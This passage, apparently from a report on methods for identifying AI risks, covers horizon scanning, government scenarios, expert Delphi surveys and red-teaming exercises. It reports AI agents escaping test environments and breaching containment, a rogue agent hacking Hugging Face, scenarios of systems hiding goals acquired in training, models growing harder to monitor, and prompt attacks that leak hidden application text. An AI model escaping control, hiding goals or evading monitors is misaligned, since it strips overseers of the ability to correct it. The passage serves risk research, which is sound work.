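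The analyst then filters the items, removing duplicates, anything outside the scope and anything with no plausible route to harm. The analyst keeps the remark because a pharmacist who answers the phone can catch a rare but dangerous error. Another analyst might have dismissed the remark as gossip. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns that scanners' biases can lead them to leave out important information.

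The analysts then group the remark with related items, such as falling call numbers at a national advice line, a pharmacy chain closing its phone desk, and a survey in which young parents say they ask a chatbot first. Each has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that families are losing a safeguard. Experts have to judge how likely and how serious this is, sometimes through a Delphi study, in which they answer anonymously in rounds. They should also consider whether parents turned to chatbots because pharmacies stopped answering the phone, rather than the reverse.

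Finally, the ministry hands the issue to someone who can act on it. It could ask the medicines regulator to have poison centres record whether a chatbot supplied the dose. Cuhls (2019) observes in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* that scanning often stops at providing information, before anyone interprets or uses it. If that happened here, the pharmacist's remark would end up in a report on emerging trends, and the poison centres would go on recording only the medicine and the quantity.

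### Too strict or too loose

The filter determines much of what a scan can find. Suppose a ministry collects 2,000 items, ten of which point to real dangers. A strict rule that accepts only items backed by a published study would keep 40 items, including two of the ten. A loose rule would keep 1,000, including nine of the ten. If experts need 20 minutes to judge each item, the strict list would take them about 13 hours and the loose one about 333.

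The strict rule excludes the pharmacist's remark until somebody has published a study of it, and by then the phone lines may have closed. Under the loose rule, experts find seven more dangers, but each takes about 46 extra hours of their time, and after reading several hundred useless items they may no longer notice a useful one. The extra hours are worthwhile if the dangers include poisoned children, but harder to justify if most are minor.

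A sensible compromise is to filter strictly but keep the rejected items, with the reason for each rejection. If a second pharmacist makes the same remark a year later, the analyst can find the first remark.

### How 32 futures became five

In 2023, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published a paper on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models and built its first set of AI scenarios. More than 70 experts took part, according to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). They began with five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They defined two extreme outcomes for each factor, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

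GO-Science published the full set in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Even lower adoption, but slightly wider access |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | AI progress slows instead of continuing |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Much wider adoption |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Much less safety |
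| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | A new scenario, Augmented Growth, takes its place |

The stories' details are more useful than their titles for finding risks. In Slow Burn, the mildest of the new set, progress slows after 2028 and most safeguards hold, but hostile states use AI agents to persuade voters, a fall in AI share prices holds back the economy, and many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and romance. A company that looked only for dangers from increasingly powerful models would have little reason to list these risks.

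GO-Science acknowledges that the uncertainties in its scenarios do not focus explicitly on social effects, and suggests that policymakers add loneliness, job quality and education. The scenarios also leave out UK government action so that departments can test their own policies against them.

### What the OECD and the International AI Safety Report listed

In 2023, the OECD held a closed workshop where its staff questioned a small group of leading AI technologists about future risks (notes published in OECD, 2023). A larger expert group then used research, discussion and a survey of its members to identify 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options (OECD, 2024), and cut each list to ten.

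The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published in November 2024, includes the following among the ten priority risks:

- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation, disinformation and fraud, with the resulting harm to democracy
- concentration of power
- incidents in critical systems
- worse inequality and poverty.

These risks are serious, but they were already familiar by 2024. A group that ranks risks by importance will tend to favour those most members already know, while a weak signal may have only one supporter. The short list is therefore a reasonable guide to what governments should work on, but the 28 risks left off it are probably more useful for finding overlooked hazards.

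The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, scans published research. It covers criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. A yearly report dates quickly, so two shorter updates came out before it, in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. Because the report relies on research, most of what it includes is well supported, but it would leave out a risk that someone has noticed and nobody has yet studied.

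These exercises share sources and people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. GO-Science cites the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, also helped write the EU's Code of Practice and sits on the EU's scientific panel.

### Do scenarios help or mislead?

Writing a scenario can bring out AI risks that people miss when they list risks from memory, since such lists mostly contain the well-known ones. For example, someone describing a night in a world without pharmacy phone lines must decide whom a worried parent calls, and may realise that nobody would answer. Scenarios can also help scanners decide where to look. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire (2017) propose using a wider range of storylines, positive as well as negative, to pick out weak signals. The positive ones matter here because a story in which chatbots answer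 medical questions so well that parents stop checking would give an analyst a reason to talk to pharmacists.

The main objection is that detail makes a story more convincing and less probable. Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance. Yet readers tend to judge longer scenarios as more likely. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations within a year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow, and gave higher estimates than the first group.

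The Take-Off scenario is open to this objection. In it, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything from 2029, the United States controls access to it with China close behind, competition takes priority over safety, and the systems hide goals acquired in training. GO-Science stresses that its scenarios are not predictions and gives no likelihoods, so readers have only their own impression of how probable Take-Off is.

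This is a good argument against using scenarios to estimate risk, but a weaker one against using them to identify risk, since an improbable story can still contain a hazard that deserves its own entry. A government can take a single step from Take-Off, such as hidden goals, and ask forecasters about that step alone.

A set of scenarios can also narrow people's thinking if they treat it as complete. The 2023 set had nothing like Augmented Growth, in which AI becomes highly capable, most workers keep their jobs and safety improves, so departments that tested their policies against its five scenarios did not test them against that future.

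### Did the scans come true?

There is little evidence on whether foresight exercises about AI are accurate. The closest thing to a check is GO-Science's comparison of its two sets of scenarios, but it records revisions and does not test accuracy. For instance, GO-Science lowered the safety score of its Knife Edge scenario from 4 to 1 to bring out the scenario's themes, so the change does not show whether real systems had become less safe.

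GO-Science expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its scenarios, so hardly any outcome could prove the set wrong. One scenario, Open Frontier, published in June 2026, describes serious harm from rogue AI systems by 2030. Weeks later a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). This resembles a success, but researchers had discussed loss of control for years, and five broad scenarios will match many events by chance.

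A fair test of horizon scanning would need specific, dated claims and a record of what the scanners rejected. The OECD could start by checking whether the ten risks it chose from its list of 38 have since caused more harm than the 28 it dropped.

### Acting without knowing the odds

Governments often have to decide before such evidence exists. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD blog post of 4 December 2026, followed incidents in which AI agents from several companies escaped their test environments. Writing in a personal capacity, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé use "risk" when people can reliably estimate both likelihood and severity, and "uncertainty" when they can't. For example, researchers may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks but not how many more attacks will follow. Policymakers can then act on weak evidence or wait for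 proof that may come too late.

The post presents a guide, produced with support from the Montreal research institute Mila, that recommends making society more resilient instead of relying only on predictions. Governments would reduce vulnerabilities, stop harm from spreading and keep the ability to change course. For example, a health ministry could pay pharmacies to keep their phone lines open, whatever the chance of a faulty chatbot update. The ministry would still need the scan, because it can't protect everything and might not know that the phone lines were a safeguard without the pharmacist's remark.

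### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has given a panel of independent experts a formal way to warn regulators about AI models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. One such condition is high-impact capability, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

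Members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority, at least 31 of the 60, must approve it. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and reasons. Under European Commission rules from March 2025, the AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert once it is complete. The AI Office either closes the alert or takes measures, such as demanding documents, evaluating the model or asking the provider to reduce the risk. Amsterdam's Participation Council could not force a decision in this way. However, the rules do not require the AI Office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert, as it must when it refuses to request information from a provider.

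The alert has strict criteria and is suited to strong evidence about a particular model. The pharmacist's remark concerns a change of habit that no single model caused, so it would be unlikely to qualify. Members can raise such matters more informally, since the Commission has invited them to propose topics for future work.

The panel's first known contribution to enforcement was also informal. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped human control, then supplied questions for the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the requests covered every breach of containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It does not mention a qualified alert.

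Those questions concerned incidents that had already happened. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This is closer to horizon scanning, because a developer that learns of the problem early can still change how it trains the next model. The AI Office probably cannot follow up many such leads. Stan reports that the office had 36 staff in its evaluation unit when its enforcement powers began in August.

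## Asking experts: elicitation and Delphi studies

An airline can estimate how often engines fail by counting past failures. Most AI risks have no such record, so people who need an estimate usually ask experts, and the answer depends heavily on how they ask. Suppose a health ministry gathers twelve experts to judge how dangerous it is that parents have stopped phoning pharmacists about doses. A famous professor speaks first and calls the danger trivial. A young poisons specialist disagrees but says nothing, and the group concludes that the danger is trivial.

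A Delphi study replaces the meeting with rounds of questionnaires:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send everybody the group's answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts answer again and may change their minds. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle.

Because nobody knows which answer is the professor's, the specialist has less reason to defer to it. The written reasons also clear up misunderstandings. If she gave a high number because she took "children" to include teenagers, she can correct the number in the next round.

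*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists three weaknesses of expert surveys: framing effects, selection bias and anchoring, which is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. Delphi studies risk anchoring because organisers deliberately show experts the group's estimates. An expert who then moves towards the group may have met a better argument, or may not want to disagree with the others.

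### Finding risks or ranking them

A Delphi study is a good way to find new risks only if it starts with an open question. For example, a ministry could ask experts what might go wrong when families get medical advice from chatbots, merge the answers into one list, and have the experts rate each risk. If the ministry hands out a finished list in the first round, it will learn how the experts rate those risks, but they can add missing ones only in the comments.

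*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a study with a more exploratory first round. In mid-2024 its organisers questioned 29 European experts on AI governance, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. They used the first round to identify disagreements about AI's risks, gaps in EU rules and other issues, then grouped the answers into themes. The numbers imply that only 12 people answered both rounds, so most of the panel never had a chance to revise an answer. The study is also a poor test of how many unfamiliar hazards an open round can find, because the organisers were looking for disagreements about policy.

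A fair way to measure that yield would be to merge duplicate risks, remove those already in a repository, and count the rest. If 30 experts each named five risks, for instance, the 150 answers might reduce to 40 distinct risks, three of them new. Such evidence is scarce for AI, although Delphi studies are common enough that a 2025 review covered 13 of them.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent ranking. The panel worked from the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, so the study could not add a category. Its new material is in the experts' comments. Under "multi-agent risks", for example, one expert described tutoring agents in schools that repeat one another's errors across course materials, a scenario specific enough to test.

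The 272 experts came from 37 countries and had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

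The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10% under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
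| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%. The order in the table means little, because the intervals overlap and the average severities range only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

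The fall from 21.5% to 12% does not measure the effect of any particular policy. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different measures. Risks that start high also have more room to fall.

The panel also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. It rated users and members of the public as the most vulnerable, and assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors. Experts agreed much more about the extremes of the scale than about the middle, reaching consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

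### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
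| Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

A risk can count as catastrophic because of harm in any one of the ten areas, so the 21.5% figure is not the chance that dangerous capabilities kill a million people. Some experts may have been thinking of deaths and others of financial losses. Harms in different areas are also hard to equate. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

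Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after six people tried out the survey, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the level below unchanged, so no level on the scale covers a loss of $50 billion.

The scale does not require a catastrophic outcome to be a single event, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described it as "an event". One panellist doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. Five years at that cost would total $100 billion without any single disaster. Cybercrime losses could also reach that total gradually. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of them to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, although only the part due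 to AI would count. Some of the panel's "catastrophes" may be large, steady losses of a kind that people already live with.

### What an average can hide

Saeri and colleagues averaged the experts' points at each level. Suppose ten experts rate the danger from medical chatbots, and four are worried while six are sceptical.

| Level | Each worried expert (4) | Each sceptic (6) | Average of all ten |
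|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 5 | 20 | 14 |
| 2. Minor | 10 | 40 | 28 |
| 3. Substantial | 15 | 25 | 21 |
| 4. Severe | 30 | 10 | 18 |
| 5. Catastrophic | 40 | 5 | 19 |
| **Mean severity** | **3.9** | **2.4** | **3.0** |

The average chance of catastrophe is (4 × 40 + 6 × 5) / 10 = 19%. Mean severity multiplies each level by its share of the points, so for the whole group it is

1 × 0.14 + 2 × 0.28 + 3 × 0.21 + 4 × 0.18 + 5 × 0.19 = 3.0

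No expert in the example gave a figure near 19%, though a reader who sees only that number might think the ten roughly agree. The median, the middle value when the answers are in order, is 5%, which gives no sign that the worried group exists. A ministry would do better to look at all ten answers and ask what the two groups disagree about.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%. Averaging the two figures would give about 10%, which neither group believed.

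In the 272-expert study, experts also disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, particularly from dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so readers can check whether the experts on a given risk fell into distinct groups or spread out evenly.

### Who answered, and what the survey left out

The people who join a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for two of their four recruitment channels, and only 20% of the 826 people invited through them took part. Others nominated themselves. Letting experts rate only their own subjects draws on their knowledge, but may also select the people most alarmed by each risk. Only nine panel members came from the companies with the most advanced models, and 79% of those who gave a region were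 in Europe or North America.

The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". An expert who rates competitive dynamics as catastrophic has probably counted a disaster that also appears under another heading.

This is one reason nobody can add the figures up. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the risks were mostly different names for the same few disasters, that chance could be little higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability, and they warn against inferring one.

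Of the 24 risks, AI welfare fitted the survey worst. None of the ten areas of harm covers harm to AI systems, so experts had to adapt the column on human rights, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and caution that the low ratings don't show the subject is unimportant. They still count AI welfare in their statement that all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

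Saeri and colleagues also argue that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, citing American guidelines on dam safety. Engineers can compare their estimates with the record of dam failures, but the panel's figures, as Saeri and colleagues point out, summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The figures are a good reason to investigate a risk further, but weak evidence that it has crossed a legal or engineering limit. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, is similarly modest in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, where he says the study identifies what experts consider "worth paying attention to now".

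### Overreliance: eighth or twentieth?

At the end of the survey, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but only 20th by severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, because only experts on overreliance rated its severity, while everyone could choose it as a concern. The scale probably matters too, because it has columns for property damage and privacy but none for lost skills, emotional dependence or weaker judgement. For example, if parents rely on AI and stop checking medicine doses, that would not count on the scale until a child fell ill.

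One expert who chose overreliance explained that it develops silently, reinforces itself and becomes very hard to reverse. These are good reasons for concern, but a scale based on deaths and financial losses does not capture them. An organisation that used only the severity ranking would put overreliance near the bottom of its list, so it should also consider which risks the experts chose.

### Why other panels give different numbers

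Forecasting tournaments also collect expert judgements, but they reward accuracy and usually ask about outcomes that can be checked later. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Repeating questions shows how opinions change as AI does, which is an advantage over a one-off Delphi study. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from wave one.

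The table compares experts' estimates from the three studies. The LEAP figures date from May and June 2026, and the tournament figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Study | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 experts | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| LEAP | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
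| LEAP | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid (medians) |
| LEAP | The same | 2050 | 1% if slow, 5% if rapid (medians) |
| Tournament | Catastrophe of that size from any cause | 2100 | 20% (median) |

Experts' estimates depend heavily on how the event is defined. For 2050, the LEAP panel gave 62% for the smaller event and at most 5% for the larger one. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, whereas Saeri and colleagues set their threshold at one million deaths or $100 billion. We should therefore expect a large gap between their figures and LEAP's estimates for 2030, even if the two groups of experts held the same views.

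Different definitions do not fully explain the gap between the two studies' estimates. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event would happen by 2031. If that figure assumes that the event happens eventually, as the preceding sentence in the source does, the overall chance by 2031 is roughly 15%. This is lower than the 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues report for a single risk by 2030, even though 50 deaths are enough to count as an event in LEAP. Gradual losses and damage to democracy, which only the 272-expert study counts, could explain some of the difference. Its use of means could also contribute, since a few very high answers raise a mean much more than a median.

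The format of the question can matter even more. In a survey of the public linked to the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. Experts are probably less susceptible, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Asking people to spread 100 points could have a similar effect, because someone who believes the chance is one in 10,000 may well enter a whole point.

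Some disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question. In the tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, changed neither group's forecasts much. This is discouraging for Delphi studies, which rely on experts learning from one another's reasons.

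Neither side's record settles the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. This is a reason to distrust sceptics whose low risk estimates assume slow progress. But participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to how worried they were about the long term.

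## Open-ended red teaming

Experts answering a survey can name only the dangers they have thought of. Testers can find others by using an AI system and noticing what goes wrong. Probing the system as an adversary would is called red teaming, a term the US military used in the 1960s for groups that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. AI companies now use the term much more loosely, sometimes for testers who play ordinary users.

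Red teaming covers two activities. In one, testers check whether they can get a system to break a known rule. For example, a developer forbids its chatbot to recommend doses of sedatives for children and asks testers to try to get a recommendation. In the other, open-ended red teaming, nobody specifies the harm in advance. A tester might spend an afternoon talking to the chatbot while posing as a tired parent and report whatever seems dangerous.

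Microsoft's testers make a similar distinction in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). They argue that benchmarks measure harms people already recognise, while red teams can explore unfamiliar capabilities and help define new categories. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming practitioners, also found that development teams who know the taxonomy in advance often strengthen a system against it, so testers who use the same taxonomy find less. Even so, Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks commit them mainly to testing within known categories.

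### How the design steers the testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which researchers told 324 American crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". The researchers gave them a short list of example topics but did not define "harmful". Nobody tried to obtain harmful code, although the models had been trained on code as well as text. The researchers could have mentioned code in the brief, but they had wanted to encourage creativity. Even with an open brief, testers may look only where they usually would.

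Narrower instructions direct red teamers more firmly. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found 13 ways in which instructions and their settings differed. They then had a language model attack itself and four other models under 45 versions of the instructions. The odds of a successful attack typically varied by a factor of 1.24 between areas of harm, almost as much as between target models (1.31). They conclude that whoever writes the instructions largely decides which risks an exercise covers.

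Simulated attacks succeeded 22% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14% when they didn't. But the simulations didn't measure whether the harms were new. An example gives testers something to copy, so it could raise the success rate while reducing the variety of harms found.

The choice of testers matters because people notice different things. A pharmacist would spot a wrong dose, while a parent might realise that the chatbot's reassuring tone had stopped them worrying. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to judge some of the answers they received. OpenAI recruits outside specialists partly for this reason, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). However, a company that recruits by subject has to decide which subjects matter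 before testing begins.

Short sessions favour harms that are easy to produce. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises and found that crowds had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stick to the easy risks. Two of the exercises that used specialists lasted six or seven months.

Payment can have the same effect. Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Some workers reused one insulting template with different words, which earned them more per hour but taught the researchers little. An hourly wage would remove that incentive, and a bonus for the first report of a new problem would encourage variety. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both an open brief and plenty of time. That combination looks promising for finding harms that aren't already listed, though specialists would have to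 judge some of the results.

### From a strange answer to a recorded hazard

Suppose a tester plays a parent who talks to a medical chatbot for an hour about a feverish child. At first the chatbot recommends checking every dose with a pharmacist, but later it stops. This becomes a recorded hazard in five steps:

1. **Observation.** The tester saves the conversation and notes what seemed wrong. OpenAI's testers usually record the prompts and answers, a category, a level of risk and their reasons for choosing that level.
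2. **Reproduction.** The developer repeats short and long conversations in different wordings. If the advice is missing from 2 of 100 short conversations and 60 of 100 long ones, the tester has probably found more than a fluke.
3. **Description.** "The chatbot forgets its warning" becomes "Parents who talk to the chatbot for a long time may no longer be told to check doses, and may give a dose that a pharmacist would have stopped."
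4. **Comparison.** An analyst searches existing taxonomies and finds "overreliance" and "lack of robustness", but nothing about warnings that fade.
5. **New entry.** The developer adds the hazard to its risk register, with an owner and a test.

Findings can get lost at any step. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises many red teams for stopping at the first step, when harmful content appears, without asking what a user could do with it. Testers may also disagree about what they have seen. When Ganguli and colleagues had several people rate how successful the attacks in the same conversations were, agreement was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

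Reviewers labelled 1,000 of the Anthropic conversations with up to two of 20 topics, and often chose "Other". This shows that the list was incomplete, but not that the testers had found new harms, because reviewers would also have chosen "Other" for a familiar harm missing from the list.

OpenAI's GPT-4o went through the whole process. Red teamers testing its speech found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues explain that after a campaign, staff check whether an existing policy covers each finding and, if none does, decide whether to write a new policy or change the intended behaviour. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to use only its preset voices, and built safeguards and an evaluation that detects when it departs from them.

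A model that copied a voice unprompted was a new hazard, though the harms it could lead to, impersonation and fraud, were already known. Many discoveries are probably of this kind, so red teamers who report "novel risks" should specify whether they mean new harms or new ways of causing known ones.

### What the public exercises counted

| Exercise | Testers | Task | Main figure published |
|---|---|---|---|
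| Anthropic, published 2022 | 324 crowdworkers | Make a chatbot behave badly | 38,961 attacks |
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | 2,244 participants | 21 set tasks | 2,702 accepted submissions |
| NIST's ARIA pilot, 2024 | 457 enrolled US residents | Obtain harmful food advice, travel errors or film spoilers | Number of participants |
| CAMLIS, 2024 | Chosen from the pilot's 30 best | Six categories from a risk list | 139 new ways to break systems |
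| Singapore, 2024 | Over 350 people in nine countries | Elicit stereotypes in several languages | Over 1,000 stereotypes |
| Singapore, 2026 | Over 80 people from 14 countries | Make applications leak hidden text | Success rates by language |

None of these figures is a count of new kinds of harm, and the organisers' main accounts do not give one. Most of the exercises could not have produced one, because they rewarded testers for breaking rules the organisers had chosen.

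In a 2023 red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks and could win a graphics card (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*). Judges accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions (*Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*). Alan Mislove, a White House official, said afterwards that such events could identify "novel AI risks", but *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) gives no example.

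OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' executive summary, which reports that people who mention their preferences in ordinary conversation may unintentionally lead a model to tell them what they want to hear. This result resembles an open-ended finding. The hazard needs no attacker, so a tally of broken rules could easily miss it. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* recounts that the following year's contest was designed to find major flaws instead of isolated failures and offered a grand prize for the best single submission. Such a prize rewards a tester for investigating one problem thoroughly.

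In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three exercises they helped to run in late 2024. At CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, the testers also had to assess whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful for red teaming, which gave them an unusual chance to point out what the list lacked. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the results remained unpublished, reportedly because of political pressure. The 139 discoveries the article mentions are new ways to break systems, but they may all lead to familiar harms.

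Singapore's first challenge elicited more than 1,000 stereotypes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations* (2026). These are all examples of one well-known harm, but the local testers revealed differences between countries that an English-language list would have lacked. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that race mattered more in Singapore's stereotypes, while religion or geography mattered more in those of other countries. A developer could use these differences to write more specific entries under "unfair discrimination".

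The newest exercise was also the most tightly defined. In January 2026, testers had three hours to find text hidden in seven simulated applications, first in English and then in a regional language. The first person to solve a task received the most points. IMDA (2026), the Singaporean agency that ran the exercise, found that three of four types of attack succeeded more often in the regional languages. The widest gap was 53% in the regional languages against 22% in English. This is useful evidence that safeguards tested in English can fail in other languages. But testers would have earned no points for noticing a different danger, such as bad medical advice in Khmer, and could only have mentioned it in the feedback session.

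### Is red teaming too vague to rely on?

In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it or what testers should report. All six exercises they examined had uncovered harmful behaviour, but no company withheld a model as a result, and only half published examples. They concluded that treating red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of safety that reassures people more than it protects them. They still supported using it, because every exercise had revealed problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They proposed questions for organisers to answer, such as how much time testers have and who must act on the results.

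Companies have partly accepted the criticism. Ahmad and colleagues agree that red teaming is not a complete solution and call for externally set thresholds for the risks it finds. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations to respond to the sceptics, and recommend starting from possible consequences instead of attack methods. Both papers describe sensible practices, but they come from companies with an interest in defending their testing, and neither includes a count of new harms.

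Other critics object to the focus on attacks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers concentrate on technical flaws in models, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that they neglect structural harms, such as models that marginalise a dialect. This objection is harder to answer than the complaint that open-ended red teaming is vague. To reduce vagueness, organisers can define the testers, time and pay precisely, and could easily report how many findings fitted no existing category. But a tester looking for one terrible answer will not notice a slight bias spread over thousands of acceptable ones.

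### SURF's search for unintended behaviour

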